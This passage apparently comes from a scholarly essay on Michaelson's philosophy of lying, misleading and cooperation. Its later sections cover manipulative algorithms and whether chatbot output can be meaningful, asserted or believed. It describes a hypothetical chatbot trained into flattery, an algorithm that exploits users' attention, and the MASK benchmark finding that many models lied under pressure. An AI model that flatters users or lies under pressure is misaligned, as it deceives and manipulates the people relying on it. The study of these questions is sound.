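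Michaelson argues that they cannot, because of how they explain communication. They follow Grice in holding that Y first accepts the literal content and then works out whom X has in mind. If so, X intends to deceive her, because he intends her to believe something he thinks false. The defenders can object that Y needs only to notice what X said, not to believe it, just as a listener can understand an ironic remark without first believing it. Michaelson himself allows that X may not care whether Y ends up believing the literal content. He also considers the reply that her false belief is only a side effect, and answers that X could have avoided it by saying "That man is a friend of mine". But a driver does not intend to wake the neighbours just because he could have taken a quieter road, so the argument against Russell is weaker than the test itself.

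A more general worry is that people may decide who has lied by first deciding what was said, in which case the test would add nothing. Michaelson replies with the example of "France is hexagonal", where it is clear whether the speaker lied but unclear what was said. The example is of limited help, because a sincere speaker is not lying whatever her sentence means. The useful cases involve deceptive speakers, and for these Michaelson relies on verdicts he takes to be uncontroversial. He says he has no empirical data on how widely people share them.

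### What is wrong with lying

Many philosophers think that if one must deceive, it is better to mislead than to lie. Jennifer Saul denies that there is any general moral difference, while Seana Shiffrin defends one, arguing that lying damages reliable channels of communication. Michaelson argues against Shiffrin in "The Lies We Tell Each Other Together", his chapter in the 2018 volume, using cases in which several people construct a lie jointly. In one, a will has unfairly favoured an uncle, and the rest of the family say that it was fair so as not to drive him away. As Viebahn observes, the lie seems to keep open a channel that the truth would have closed. Shiffrin could reply that she is concerned with reliable channels, and that the family can no longer speak reliably about the will. That is a loss, but probably a smaller one than losing touch with the uncle altogether.

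Shiffrin also holds that a liar offers the listener a warrant to believe what he says, and that someone who merely misleads does not. Michaelson objects that a misleading speaker can offer one too. Viebahn suspects the misleading speaker's warrant is weaker, because listeners can challenge an outright assertion more directly. Michaelson also thinks the family's lie is a problem for Stalnaker's theory of assertion, presumably because the relatives all know the will was unfair and can hardly be seriously proposing to take its fairness for granted. If he is right, the example also casts doubt on the definition of lying that his co-editor based on that theory.

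Michaelson's chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of Lying*, "Lying, Testimony, and Epistemic Vigilance" (2019), connects lying with a debate about how listeners protect themselves. Dan Sperber and colleagues, who introduced the phrase "epistemic vigilance", argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people have a suite of cognitive mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, and that these keep communication worthwhile despite the risk. Michaelian, in *The evolution of testimony*, replies that communication stays worthwhile mostly because speakers are honest.

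Michaelson and Stokke then wrote "Lying, Deception, and Epistemic Advantage" (2021). A deceiver normally has an epistemic advantage because she knows something her victim does not. Levc, in a thesis chapter with almost the same title, argues that misleading can be worse than lying because it leaves the victim less able to discover the deception. The doctor's listener could check every word of "The last time I saw him, he was fine" and find nothing false.

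### Dissembling and cooperation

Michaelson's Leverhulme project, "Meaning and Dissembling", gives deceit a much larger role in communication than most accounts do. Those accounts treat honest and helpful talk as the basic case and deceit as a departure from it. Grice is the most influential source in philosophy for this cooperative view. In his statement for King's College London, Michaelson grants that many organisms do something that looks like signalling, but he expects sophisticated dissembling to separate people even from "our nearby primate cousins".

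Grice held that people in conversation expect each other to say what the shared purpose of the talk requires. That expectation explains how speakers can convey more than they say. If a doctor says that a patient was fine when he last saw him, a listener assumes that the doctor is being as informative as he can and concludes that the patient is still well.

Michaelian draws on research into animal signalling to explain why human communication is reliable, but if honesty also sustains the signals of other species, it cannot be what is special about ours. Deception is not unique to humans either. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, define it for biology by its function, which is to cause a misinformative state in another organism. On a definition like that, a harmless insect that looks like a wasp can deceive a bird without intending to. Michaelson's claim therefore depends on the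 word "sophisticated". The doctor's answer is a good candidate for what he means, because the doctor chooses a true sentence to lead his listener to a false conclusion and can later insist that he told the truth.

Grice's successors can use the same example to argue that this kind of dissembling depends on an expectation of cooperation, so cooperation would seem to come first. The doctor's answer deceives only because the listener takes him to be cooperating. If she expected nothing useful from him, she would draw no conclusion about how the patient is now. Michaelson might answer that listeners may expect cooperation even when speakers don't cooperate.

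In reply, Berstler (2025) concedes that Grice was wrong to assume that speakers aim to exchange information cooperatively, but argues that he needed to assume only that they aim to *appear* to. An honest doctor and a deceitful one both keep up that appearance, so Grice can explain what each conveys in the same way. This is the strongest defence of Grice, because it gives up the doubtful claim about speakers' motives and keeps the explanation. It also brings his view closer to Michaelson's, since keeping up an appearance of cooperation while pursuing some other aim is close to dissembling.

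Evidence about apes could help decide which capacity is distinctively human. If apes signal cooperatively but never mislead one another with a true signal, Michaelson's proposal gains support. If they mislead one another in this way but don't signal cooperatively, Grice's successors have the better explanation.

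## Machines that manipulate and text written by AI

In his papers with Jessica Pepp and Rachel Sterken on online speech, Michaelson has been more interested in unintended harm than in deliberate deception, such as a doctor's dissembling.

Pepp, Michaelson and Sterken (2019), in *What's New About Fake News?*, define fake news as the broad spread of stories that people treat as products of standard journalistic practices when they are not. The stories need not be false, and no one has to intend to deceive. Other philosophers had included intentions in their definitions. Regina Rini, for example, requires that the creators know the story is significantly false and want to deceive at least some readers. Pepp and colleagues respond with the example of Pizzagate, the 2016 story that prominent Democrats were running a paedophile ring out of a Washington pizzeria. It began with a Twitter account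 that a white supremacist ran while posing as a Jewish lawyer. They argue that even if he had sincerely believed he had cracked a code in Hillary Clinton's emails, in which "cheese pizza" stood for child pornography because the initials match, the story could have spread just as it did and would still have been fake news.

The same reasoning applies to machines. Programmers might train a system only to attract views, and it might end up producing news-like stories because those attract the most, even though none of the programmers had thought of deceiving anyone. A referee for the journal raised the case of an algorithm that predicts events in inaccessible places more accurately than reporters can. Pepp and colleagues accept that its output would be fake news if people widely treated it as journalism, because journalism also shows readers why they should believe a story. Calling an accurate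 report fake is odd, but it follows from their definition. The same would be true of an accurate article that a chatbot wrote and nobody checked.

The three then asked what people do when they pass such stories on. In 2019 they had called sharing on social media a new kind of speech act, distinct from assertion. In *On Retweeting*, Sterken, Pepp and Michaelson (2021) treat a retweet without comment as something more basic, a "locutionary act". This is J. L. Austin's term for producing meaningful words, as opposed to what a speaker does with them, such as asserting or warning. If they are right, someone can share a sentence with thousands of readers without asserting it, and the norms of assertion do not directly apply.

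### Manipulation without intentions

"Manipulative Machines" (2022), which the three wrote with Matthew McKeever, opens with a superintelligence that is allowed only to answer questions, so it could do harm only through what its answers led people to do. The four ask what it would be for any machine to manipulate people, from Facebook's advertising algorithm to a superintelligence. They take no stand on how great a threat the superintelligence would pose.

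Marcia Baron, who has written influentially on manipulation, holds that it requires intent. Most philosophers who work on the subject agree, according to the popular version of the chapter that Cardiff University published. They think a manipulator intends, consciously or not, to get someone to do something, and shows too little concern for that person as an agent. Algorithms do not seem to have intentions. Michaelson and his co-authors describe a hypothetical case in which the engineer is innocent, which counts against the idea that the engineers are the real manipulators.

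An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users, measured by how long they watch and how often they click. After some training, it shows Americans of all political views extreme right-wing videos urging insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns. Some users like the videos, and others find them repulsive but cannot look away. The engineer did not foresee this. Something seems to have manipulated at least the users who are repelled, and the algorithm is the only candidate.

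Baron could simply deny that anyone has manipulated these users, however badly the videos affect them. The example shows that people are inclined to talk of manipulation without a human manipulator, but not that they are right to. The chapter considers three ways of responding to this kind of talk:

- The conservative approach keeps our present concept. It starts from influence-centred accounts, which define manipulation by its effect on the target, and adjusts them slightly so that they cover machines.
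- The dismissive approach holds that it does not much matter whether machines literally manipulate people, as long as describing them that way helps us make sense of our dealings with them.
- The ameliorative approach asks which concept would serve us best, and revises the one we have.

The programmer Simon Willison has defended similarly loose talk about lying. In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them, not debate linguistics*, he agrees that language models have no intent. He still thinks it is worth telling people that ChatGPT will lie to them, because science fiction has taught them to expect a computer that never lies. That is a good reason for a warning, but it is less helpful in deciding which systems a rule against manipulation covers.

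Influence-centred accounts define manipulation as influence that makes a person's beliefs, emotions or desires fall short of some ideal, for instance by bypassing her rational decision-making. These accounts have trouble with cases in which nothing manipulates anyone. A smear of mud that someone mistakes for a crack gives her a false belief but does not manipulate her. In another example, Daniel is three months sober and has recently left a relationship built on heavy drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his ex-partner, and he is suddenly desperate to get drunk. The stranger's face has bypassed Daniel's judgment, but the stranger has not manipulated him.

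Michaelson and his co-authors therefore add a condition. A feature's influence on people is manipulation only if the feature is there partly *because* it tends to have that influence. The mud is not there because people take it for a crack, and the stranger's looks do not depend on how Daniel will react to them. The Instagram algorithm, by contrast, shows people the videos partly because doing so tends to make them watch more than they would rationally have chosen to. No one needs to have intended this. Biologists similarly define deception by its function.

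The condition depends on a feature's history, so it can apply to only one of two identical features. Suppose an advertising system had shown thousands of faces to people who had recently given up drinking and settled on the one that sold the most alcohol. If Daniel saw that face on his phone, it would meet the condition, even if it looked exactly like the stranger's.

In the example, the videos that the Instagram algorithm selects hold attention by bypassing people's judgment. This answers the objection that the algorithm selects videos for holding attention and bypasses judgment only as a side effect. The answer is less clear when the same video grips some viewers against their better judgment and gives others what they would want on reflection. The condition is also easy to meet. A baby's cry makes parents act before they think, and babies presumably cry partly because it has this effect,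 but few people would call it manipulation. The condition is meant to be necessary, not sufficient, so this case does not refute it, but a full account needs something more.

The four tentatively prefer the ameliorative approach. This is a sensible response to Baron, since it lets them grant that she may be right about our current concept. The Cardiff post goes further, concluding that algorithms "really can manipulate people". It also defends an intention-free concept on practical grounds, since people need to know who is responsible for the harm and how to prevent some of it. On this view the algorithm is the manipulator, but the company has the duty to take precautions before releasing it.

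Someone who favours the dismissive approach could reply that companies have this duty anyway, because the videos do harm, whatever we call it. But an investigator who applies the revised concept must also ask why a system behaves as it does, and she can study that without finding anyone who intended the behaviour.

### A chatbot that flatters

Michaelson does not seem to have published anything on whether AI-written text can be a lie, so what follows applies his accounts and does not report his opinion.

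Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. Suppose raters tend to prefer answers that praise them, and training therefore produces a chatbot that flatters. A user shows it a dull short story, and it calls the story brilliant. Encouraged, she stops revising and keeps paying for the service. The chatbot flatters partly because flattery tends to win people over, and if it does so by bypassing their judgment, it meets the condition in "Manipulative Machines". The user need not have been one of the raters, because the condition concerns what the flattery *tends* to do. A chatbot that praised good and bad stories alike because of a programming error would not meet it.

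Whether the chatbot has lied is a much harder question. On the starting definition, it lied only if its reply meant something, it asserted what the reply meant, and it believed that the story is not brilliant. Philosophers have disputed each of these conditions for language models.

### Whether the words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack those intentions. In one example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge her statement false. If so, her intention helps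 determine what "bat" means here, even though none of her listeners would guess it.

They then extend the point to all words. Any string of sounds or letters could belong to countless possible languages, so something has to connect each use of it with English. Human speakers' beliefs and intentions make this connection, though often not consciously. They argue that a language model has nothing comparable. It breaks text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, converts these into lists of numbers called vectors, and learns to predict which token comes next. They add that "bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to an animal or sports equipment.

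That last claim is true only of the first stage of processing. The later layers of a language model adjust each token's vector to the words around it, so "bat" in a sentence about caves ends up with a different vector from "bat" in a sentence about cricket. This weakens the argument that nothing inside the model could distinguish the two meanings, though it does not show that the model intends to refer to animals.

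Michaelson's theory of reference is hard to reconcile with part of their case. They hold that Sita cannot use "boot" in Toronto to refer to the luggage space of a car, because she has no reason to think Canadians will understand her. This is close to the Gricean requirement that Michaelson argued against with the example of the banker and his Camry. But his own Direct Expression View tends to support their conclusion for a different reason, since if to refer is to put a thought into words, a machine without thoughts cannot refer to anything with "that".

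Michaelson's work on other words leaves more room for machines to refer. He solved the answering-machine paradox by letting conventions for each channel determine what "I" and "now" pick out, and people could develop such conventions for chatbots too. On his causal theory, a name's history determines who bears it, but that doesn't settle which bearer is meant when a name has several. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a model telling a customer called Muhammad his credit score, when most uses of "Muhammad" in its training data refer to a famous boxer. Michaelson thinks a speaker's state of mind determines which Muhammad they refer to, so for a chatbot with no state of mind, something else would have to determine this.

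Pepp (2024), in *Is LLM Meaning an illusion?*, takes up Kaplan's distinction between "subjectivist" and "consumerist" semantics. On the subjectivist view, speakers give their words meaning through their beliefs and intentions. On the consumerist view, speakers use words that already have a meaning in the language. Pepp argues that human speech has meaning in both ways, while a language model's output has it only in the consumerist way. On her account, the output is still really meaningful. If she is right, a chatbot could mislead someone but could not do what the banker did, because the banker had a particular car in mind and the chatbot has nothing in mind.

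Others reach a similar conclusion from Kripke's work. Koch (2025), in *Babbling stochastic parrots?*, defends a Kripkean argument that language models can refer. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words inherit their reference from the community whose texts it learned from. In their example, a student reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. Gödel proved it, and she knows nothing else about Peano, but she has still said something false about Peano. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Kripke himself required a person who learns a name to intend to use it as the people she heard it from did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give her pet aardvark that name is no longer using it to refer to the emperor.

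To explain why chatbots seem to make sense, Hattiangadi and Schoubye borrow the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of an ant that leaves a trail in the sand. If the trail happened to look like "A bat is stuck in the window", a passer-by would read it as English while knowing that the ant had said nothing. They call this kind of meaning "ersatz", and think that people give it to chatbot output because doing so is useful. For example, someone who asks whether any mammals can fly, and gets an answer about bats, will learn something by taking "bat" to refer to the animal.

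The comparison with the ant is the weakest part of their paper. The ant's trail looks like English by coincidence, whereas a model produces English sentences because people have used English to say things. As they admit, a photocopy is meaningful for a related reason, although the photocopier intends nothing. They answer that a photocopier preserves the meaning of a particular text, while a language model composes new sentences and so has no original meaning to preserve. This is a real difference, but people also understand new sentences from the meanings of familiar words, and Pepp can say that those meanings belong to the language.

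Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree that chatbot output is meaningful but see no need for a new theory to explain it. People usually intend to communicate something and usually succeed, but what they produce can differ from what they had in mind. One example is the man who pointed at Agnew's picture while thinking of Carnap's. If meaning can differ from intention in human speech, a theory of human language may already cover machines. Michaelson's constraint theory doesn't separate meaning from intention in this example, since the man also intended to refer to the picture behind him.

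### Whether a chatbot asserts anything

If Michaelson and his colleagues are right about bare retweets, words can be meaningful without being an assertion. When someone tells a friend that the bank is open on Sundays, she takes on an obligation to that friend in particular that the claim be true, and he can complain to her if the bank is shut. Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that assertions and promises are hard to make sense of without such obligations. A chatbot does not seem able to have obligations to anyone.

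Many philosophers treat a chatbot as a proxy through which the company or its engineers make assertions. Löhr accepts this for simple transactions. If Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, orders chocolate and socks arrive, Amazon owes the apology. But he also imagines a more advanced Alexa that keeps learning in its owner's home. The owner asks it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon can say that the device works as advertised and is still learning. Löhr concludes that nobody is responsible for what this Alexa said. We must then either broaden our notion of responsibility to include chatbots, or accept that they do not really speak and that we have no words for what they do. He prefers the first option.

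Löhr excuses Amazon too easily. A company that sells an assistant knowing it will sometimes give false information has chosen to expose its customers to that information, and a warning in the manual does not obviously cancel what the company owes them. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn also give a reason to doubt that chatbots themselves can be responsible. They consider the idea that asserting something exposes the speaker to a sanction, the loss of credibility, and that this sanction must be bad for the speaker. The systems they examined have no interests, so nothing can be bad for those systems.

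Manipulation, as Michaelson and his co-authors define it, avoids this problem, since an algorithm can be the manipulator while a company bears the responsibility. If Löhr is right, assertion does not allow this division, because whoever asserts something becomes answerable for it. Löhr's paper and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's both appear in *Communicating with AI* (2026), which Sterken edited with Herman Cappelen.

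### Whether a chatbot believes anything

In 2023 a lawyer used ChatGPT to research a legal brief, and it cited cases that did not exist. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* describes such errors as bullshit, a term philosophers use for speech produced without regard for whether it is true. The term suits the invented cases better than "lie" does, because a lie would require that ChatGPT represented the truth but stated something else, and nothing suggests that it did.

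The MASK test, which researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in 2025, looks for that sign. The researchers ask a model about some matter in several neutral ways, and count the answer it gives consistently as its belief. They also give it a reason to say something else, for example by having it write for a company with something to hide. The model counts as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts its neutral answer. If it gets the facts wrong both times, it is only mistaken. The researchers tested thirty models on about 1,500 examples. Many of the models lied often under pressure, and the larger ones were more accurate but not more honest.

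A consistent answer to neutral questions is a reasonable stand-in for a belief, though most philosophers mean much more by the term. It gives the right result in Pepp's case of Sue, who saw her rival from behind without recognising him. If asked neutrally whether Tom had skipped work, Sue would say no, so her statement to her boss would count as a lie.

MASK is less informative about the assertion condition. A model instructed to write for a company might resemble a press officer, who lies if she says what she believes is false, or an actor, who does not lie by doing so. The customer who reads the message does not know it is a performance, which favours the comparison with the press officer. But if Butlin and Viebahn are right, a chatbot is not a good candidate for asserting anything, however sharply its two answers conflict.

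One could try the same method on the chatbot that flatters by giving it the dull story again, this time as a stranger's work, and asking how good it is. If it consistently called the story dull, that would be some evidence that its earlier praise contradicted what it believed. If it called the story brilliant again, it might just be a poor judge of fiction, in which case its praise would not be a lie. The praise could still be manipulative if training had produced it because praise wins people over.
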